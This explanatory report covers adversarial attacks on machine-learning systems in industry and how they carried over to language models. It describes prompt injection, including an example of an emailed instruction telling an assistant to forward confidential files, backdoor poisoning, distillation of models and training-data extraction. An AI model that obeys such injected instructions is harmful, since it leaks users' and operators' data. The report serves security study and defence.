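*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) is the survey that comes closest to measuring how often attacks occurred. The researchers asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3 percent) said yes, and the researchers then asked what had happened.

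| What the practitioner described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attacks not aimed at a model, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6 percent of the sample, clearly described one of the attacks that researchers study. Two of the five cases involved the autonomous vehicles whose errors may have been accidents. In the other evasion case, job seekers gamed a recruitment system. In one of the poisoning cases, employees of a partner company in the supply chain, who feared that automation would replace them, delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data. A limit on reports from each outside account would not have stopped them.

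The true share could be higher, because some of the nine unclear replies may describe attacks on models and nobody can report an attack they didn't notice. It could also be lower, because the researchers recruited partly through online groups for machine-learning security, whose members probably look for such attacks more than other developers do. The researchers also asked about an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model. Most participants rated it below the real attacks, but some were very concerned about it, so the survey's answers about concern should be read with some caution.

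Practitioners reported more protective measures if their systems had been circumvented before or if they expected an attack. These measures included general precautions such as documentation and incident response plans, so a company might have several of them and still have no way to detect a crafted input.

For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. However, the researchers made six comparisons, and neither security result would remain significant after a standard correction for that number. The finding is plausible, but confirming it would require a much larger sample.

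### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In July 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented survey results at a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. When asked about defending their models against attacks, many practitioners had in effect replied "Why do so?" Several industry participants at the seminar said that real attackers guess. These conversations led Apruzzese and others, including employees of Meta and the antivirus company Norton, to write their paper. They argue that researchers had studied attackers who knew more, and were more willing to use mathematics, than real attackers.

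Their main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a well-known site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain, which meant a person had to check them. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial, then examined how each could have confused the detector.

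Some phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched a company's logo, changed the style of its name, or left the name out. Others had misspelled words such as "password". Phishers had used some of these tricks for decades. None of the tricks requires a gradient, and neither did hiding domain names in Gmail spam.

However, the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Any page it confidently misclassified as harmless would never have reached the analysts, and well-made adversarial inputs often produce that result. The researchers also concede that they could not be certain how the 100 pages were made without asking the phishers. In a 2023 talk with the same title, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

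Facebook's defences against spam provide a second argument. The company arranges them in four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, which stops most attempts to query the system repeatedly in a short time.
2. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or hijacked.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike a normal user's, such as posting unusually fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for instance with a neural network that recognises nudity.

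Most academic attacks target only the last of Facebook's four layers, but a spammer has to get past all of them and usually cannot tell which one blocked him. The response may also vary or come late, so he cannot rely on it to estimate a gradient. These obstacles make attacks that need thousands of answers from one model much less practical at Facebook, but they do not protect a company that sells direct access to a single classifier.

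Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams evaded every detector with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 608 was one person, who finished within 12 days. The winners, a team of two, used 320 but sent their last entry on day 42, after waiting to see how others did. Ranking the attacks by number of queries would therefore put them in the wrong order of effort, because it leaves out the attacker's time and skill.

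The winners relied on expert knowledge of web pages, which supports the view that attackers don't need gradients. But they had first planned to build a copy of the detectors, and dropped the plan because the rules rewarded using few queries. A criminal without that incentive might have built the copy.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that calculating an adversarial input is not the expensive part of an attack. The criminal also has to build a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. Berlin asked why his company should prioritize adversarial inputs when more common attacks were already getting past its detection.

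Later papers have mostly repeated this argument without adding new incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed the literature and found limited evidence of real attacks on the average organisation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), citing Apruzzese and his co-authors, reports no concrete case of an intruder using gradients to evade network monitoring. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) counters that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, which resembles a gradient attack. If so, a test with gradients still reveals weaknesses that an attacker without gradients could find, though perhaps more slowly.

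### An exposure that companies could not see

The opposing view starts from the products that researchers broke, including Cylance's and Proofpoint's. Neither company announced its product's weakness before outsiders found it. Kumar and his co-authors found that most organisations had no means of detecting such crimes, so the absence of reported ones is weak reassurance.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems, and compared the answers with the conditions that academic attacks require. About 35 percent worked on systems that met the basic conditions for black-box evasion. Only 4.1 percent described a system open to white-box evasion, and 6.6 percent said that outsiders could reach the training data. Forty-eight percent adapted models from third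 parties, which could introduce a backdoor.

The next table shows how many queries outsiders could send. Its last two columns count the published attacks that needed that many queries, according to two reviews the researchers used. About 19 percent of practitioners did not answer.

| Queries | Practitioners whose systems allowed them | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
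| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | about 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – | – |

The researchers concluded that academics often assumed attackers had more access than they do, since more than half of the systems allowed fewer than 100 queries or none. They also concluded that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible in practice. Both conclusions fit the table, because about one system in six had no query limit. The figures may understate the risk from paying customers, because the questionnaire grouped them with company employees rather than outsiders. The figures also describe 2023, after companies had several more years to restrict access.

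A model can be vulnerable without anyone attacking it. Skilled people carried out the demonstrations to show that the models could be fooled, and the published accounts of the Cylance and Proofpoint cases do not identify a criminal who used either method.

The two sides agree on more than the title of Apruzzese's paper suggests. He and his co-authors accept that phishers evaded commercial models with some success. Skylight's bypass, the best-known demonstration on a security product, used no gradients. Both sides also say owners must examine the whole system, including what its logs, headers and error messages reveal.

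They differ over how much a company should spend on an attack that nobody has seen. Suppose a defence costs $50,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $1 million (both figures invented). If the chance of such an attack is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $10,000 and the defence is a waste of money. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $100,000 and the defence is worth buying. None of the surveys is enough to tell which probability applies to a particular company. Cheap measures such as removing an unnecessary header make sense in both cases, but retraining a classifier in a way that nearly doubles its errors makes sense only if the owner has good reason to expect an attack.

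### How a profession formed

Researchers built the first tools for testing models, which were free software libraries of ready-made attacks. Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and others released CleverHans in 2016, researchers in Tübingen released Foolbox in 2017, and IBM released its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018. A developer loads a model, chooses an attack such as the fast gradient sign method, sets how much the attack can change each input, and measures how many altered inputs the model gets wrong.

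Such a test can reveal a weakness before release, but it does not monitor a deployed model, and it covers only the attacks in the library. In early 2020, Kumar and his co-authors still listed model stealing, model inversion and membership inference as attacks the tools should be extended to cover. They also wanted the tests to run automatically whenever a developer changed the code.

Security staff also needed a common vocabulary. In November 2019, Kumar and others at Microsoft and Harvard published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems*, which separates failures that an attacker causes from accidental ones, such as a shift in the data. The interviewees chose from its list of eleven intentional failures. The interview study then called for a searchable collection of attacks modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders break into computer networks, and for researchers to register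 weaknesses in models as they would other software flaws. MITRE published the entry for Proofpoint's leaked scores the following month.

Microsoft, MITRE, IBM, Nvidia and other organizations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020. Each column lists techniques an attacker might use at one stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. An analyst could divide the Proofpoint case into collecting the scores, training a copy, using the copy to write emails, and evading the filter, then look for evidence or ways to block the attacker at each step. In 2021 MITRE developed the matrix into ATLAS, a public knowledge base. Its case studies include researchers' exercises as well as actual incidents, so the number of cases is not a measure of crime.

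Companies then began to sell protection for models. HiddenLayer started business on July 19, 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Startup Aims to Secure AI, Machine Learning Development* (2022). It offered "machine learning detection and response", which SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform* called the first of what might become a new type of product. Other companies were already working on model security, including Robust Intelligence, which employed one of Apruzzese's co-authors.

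HiddenLayer's launch statement cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30 percent of all "AI cyberattacks" in 2022 would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial inputs. Apruzzese and his co-authors quote the forecast as 30 percent of all cyberattacks, which would be a much larger number. The surveys provide no evidence that either version came true.

SecurityWeek reported that two of HiddenLayer's three founders, Chris Sestito and Tanner Burns, had worked at Cylance, and a company biography says that the third, James Ballard, did malware research at Cylance and BlackBerry. HiddenLayer's account of what happened at Cylance is less reliable. It describes "a real-world adversarial artificial intelligence attack" in 2019 that let attackers produce files able to "infect every Cylance customer". If this refers to the bypass published that July, the attackers were Skylight's researchers,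 and their method did not work on every file.

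## Which of these attacks and defences carried over to language models?

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version. The company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months, and had found "minimal evidence of misuse" when it decided to publish the two largest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Staged release was controversial, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), though some researchers still recommend it.

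OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, not that they would deceive the model. A model that writes fake news on request is working as designed, whereas a spammer who gets past Gmail's filter makes the filter fail at its task. Attackers later tried to deceive, poison and copy language models as well.

### One channel and no correct label

A classifier returns one of a fixed set of labels, while a language model takes text of almost any length and generates more. A company that builds an assistant on such a model combines its own instructions, the user's question and any documents the assistant needs into one stream of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces many security flaws to this design, because an attacker who controls some of the data can insert instructions into the same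 stream. It compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes text from a web form as a command.

Errors are also harder to count in language models. A classifier either labels an altered stop sign correctly or it doesn't, but an email has many acceptable summaries. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these tests count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses.

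NIST's taxonomy treats classifiers as "predictive AI" and language models as "generative AI". For both, it keeps the integrity and availability attacks that Barreno and colleagues distinguished in 2006, along with attacks on privacy and the supply chain. For generative models it adds misuse, which means getting round restrictions on what a model may produce.

| Attack on classifiers | Counterpart for generative models | Main change |
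|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Prompt injection | The attacker inserts instructions |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | The same | Much of the training data comes from the open web |
| Model extraction | The same | Copying the model's abilities can matter more than copying its parameters |
| Membership inference | The same, plus extraction of training data | The model may repeat its training text |
| None | Misuse | The attacker wants forbidden output |
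| None | Prompt extraction | The attacker wants the operator's hidden instructions |

The new misuse category covers only part of what worried OpenAI in 2019, since GPT-2 had no such restrictions to get round. The older categories still matter for the predictive systems they were meant to cover. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these systems still accounted for most industrial uses of AI.

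### From evasion to prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text a model reads to make it do something its operator or user did not intend. The attacker may be the user, but in an indirect injection a third party plants the instructions in a document or web page. Suppose an AI assistant can read an employee's email and send replies. A stranger emails the employee an instruction for the assistant to forward confidential files. If the assistant obeys, the employee has done nothing wrong and may never notice the instruction.

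Like an adversarial input, the message takes effect when the model reads it and leaves the parameters unchanged. It also resembles the Gmail spammer's hidden list of domain names, because software reads text that the recipient may overlook. Attacks can also still transfer between models. Vassilev and colleagues report that text crafted using the parameters of an openly published model can also work on models that customers reach only through an API.

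A prompt injection resembles an adversarial input, but the attacker may get the model to take an action rather than assign a wrong label. The damage therefore depends on which files and programs the model can use.

Researchers studying image classifiers could require an altered picture to stay close to the original, for example within 8 of 255 brightness levels at every pixel, which let them compare attacks and defences. No similar limit makes sense for an email that may contain any text. Gradients are also a much poorer guide for attacks on language models, because an attacker cannot raise a word by 0.02 as he can a pixel's value. Rando and colleagues write that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers had outperformed people.

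Developers can train a model to resist known injections, but Vassilev and colleagues found that current models remained highly vulnerable. They therefore advise companies to design systems assuming that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. In the office example, the company could require an employee to approve any email that contains confidential files, which would limit the damage if the model obeyed the stranger.

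### Poisoning by number instead of percentage

Researchers had usually measured poisoning as a share of the training data, such as the 1 percent of messages in the attack on SpamBayes. By that measure, large language models looked safer than small ones because an attacker would have to poison more text. One percent of 6 billion tokens (words and word fragments) is 60 million, while 1 percent of 260 billion is 2.6 billion.

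Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and inserted documents meant to create a backdoor. The number of documents they needed stayed nearly constant, so the poisoned share could be about 43 times smaller in the largest data set than in the smallest. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task.

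The result weakens the argument that a large data set dilutes an attack. It is less clear how far it applies to leading commercial models, because few researchers can repeat training runs that can cost millions of dollars. Rando and colleagues also note that later training may overwrite earlier poisoning. But Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training, much as the traffic-sign backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs.

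Many checks designed for spam filters are of little use for language models. A developer who collects text from millions of websites cannot cap the reports from each account, and testing each document by retraining the model would cost far too much. Some data sets are lists of web addresses, so someone who buys one of the listed domains can change what developers download. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers provide cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether a page has changed. A hash would not expose a page that was already malicious when the publisher listed it.

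### Copying on an industrial scale

By 2026 American AI companies were accusing Chinese competitors of secretly copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026), and in February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek was using new methods to avoid detection.

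Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures in February for the copying of its model Claude. A second Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September. The table combines the February figures with the September figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Anthropic's report | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period given |
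|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | – |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

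The basic method is still to build a substitute model, which reproduces abilities such as writing code without recovering the original model's parameters. Exact extraction carried over in a narrower form. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment that recovered one layer of parameters from commercial language models.

Some language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their developers can show or withhold this reasoning, much as earlier services could return a probability or only a label. The reasoning is more useful for training a copy than the answer alone. OpenAI withholds it, but the company's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a campaign to extract it that began by early July. OpenAI says the operators manipulated interactions with the model and did not break its encryption or get into a database.

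All these figures come from the companies that say they were copied, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind them. Anthropic's February post also used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, supports the general accusation and names six companies, five of which are among the seven Anthropic named. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission. Those accusations may make their complaint less fair, but they don't affect whether the copying took place.

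The number of exchanges also does not measure how much a competitor's model improved. Some of the traffic may have had a purpose other than improving a model, since Anthropic says Moonshot AI and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers.

### Recovering text from GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered training text from GPT-2 without starting from a known record. They had the model generate text from many different openings, used membership inference to select passages it had probably memorised, and checked these by hand. Unlike model inversion, this recovered particular passages of training text, about 600 in all.

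*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later found far more, counting 165,628 distinct memorised sequences in GPT-2's output. It put GPT-2's memorisation rate at 0.135 percent and that of a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, at 0.294 percent. Even at these low rates, a model that writes billions of words can repeat a great deal of text. Vassilev and colleagues add that larger models are generally more likely to repeat text exactly, and that attackers extract more if they already know part of a text.

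The evidence for membership inference against language models is weaker than the evidence for text recovery. A fair test requires texts that were in the training data and comparable texts that were not. Developers rarely publish their training data, so some researchers choose the outside texts afterwards. If those texts are newer than the training texts, an attack may appear to detect membership when the result only reflects mentions of recent events.

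Rando and colleagues also question what membership means when the web contains many copies and summaries of the same work. A model may know much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopaedia articles without having trained on the book. Recovering a long passage word for word is better evidence, but it does not show which copy the model learned from.

### From drift statistics to groups of accounts

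The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the population stability index still work on any number a language-model service records, such as the length of prompts or the share of requests it refuses. For free text, a tool such as SageMaker Model Monitor (now closed to new customers) can compare the average meaning of many requests with a baseline, but one malicious instruction in one document would barely change that average.

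Services therefore also use models that classify each prompt or answer as harmful or harmless. Vassilev and colleagues describe these classifiers as an extra layer of defence, but warn that attackers can fool them too and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. Some detectors instead measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. This can flag the gibberish that automated attacks often produce, but an instruction in ordinary English may have low perplexity.

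Another defence, similar to feature squeezing, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. The changes are meant to disrupt an attack without changing the meaning of a legitimate request. Like squeezing, this defence requires several runs of the model for each query, and it may make the answers worse.

Companies detect copying mainly by comparing queries and accounts. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for expert data analysis looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same ability. Anthropic also looked for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and related network addresses. Such comparisons extend stateful detection from single clients, as in PRADA, to groups of accounts.

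The February figures show why it matters to look at accounts as a group. About 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to roughly 670 per account, which any busy customer might send. Alibaba's alleged campaign was more concentrated. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), it reached almost 3 million exchanges a day and used more than 3,500 accounts. If all the accounts were active on such a day, each sent fewer than 900 on average, so a daily limit would still have had to be strict to catch them. Anthropic linked the accounts through a single fixed prompt they shared, which would have meant little in one account's records.

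Attackers have adapted to this kind of monitoring too. Anthropic says one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers. The three US agencies report that companies spread their queries over several providers so that none would see the whole campaign. Anthropic responded by sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers and checking some kinds of account more strictly.

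Detection has had some success. Anthropic says it found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up an attempt on Anthropic's most advanced model because its defences were harder to overcome, then turned to an older one. But the campaign attributed to Alibaba came after Anthropic had described its detectors in February, and it was more than nine times the size of the three earlier campaigns combined. Better detection may account for part of the increase.

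### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. Their argument carries some weight because two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the earlier problems. They note that researchers still cannot make image classifiers reliably resist small changes to pixels, although that problem has been clearly defined for a decade. With language models, researchers often have no agreed definition of harm and no limit on what the attacker can do. They also often lack a stable product to test, because companies update their models without announcing it.

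Rando and colleagues also describe several opposing views. One is that the problems seem harder only because researchers have stopped studying artificial ones and started studying real security. Another is that preventing harmful answers may be easier than classifying correctly, because a model need only refuse certain requests in every context. They reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, or split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

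Supporters of current defences point out that newer models are harder to attack and that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce harm enough. Rando and colleagues accept that ordinary users benefit, but say the progress is against average attacks, not the worst ones. They also object that outsiders cannot properly test complicated, secret defences. A company that mainly wants fewer incidents may reasonably accept such defences, but they are less satisfactory when one successful attack could do great harm.

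The argument applies more to some of the attacks that carried over than to others. Harmful answers are hard to define, but Rando and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can test for prompt injection by checking whether an assistant sent a particular email. For research meant to improve scientific understanding, they recommend narrow questions with measurable answers. Later that year, Rando co-wrote a study of one such question, whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows with the size of the data set.
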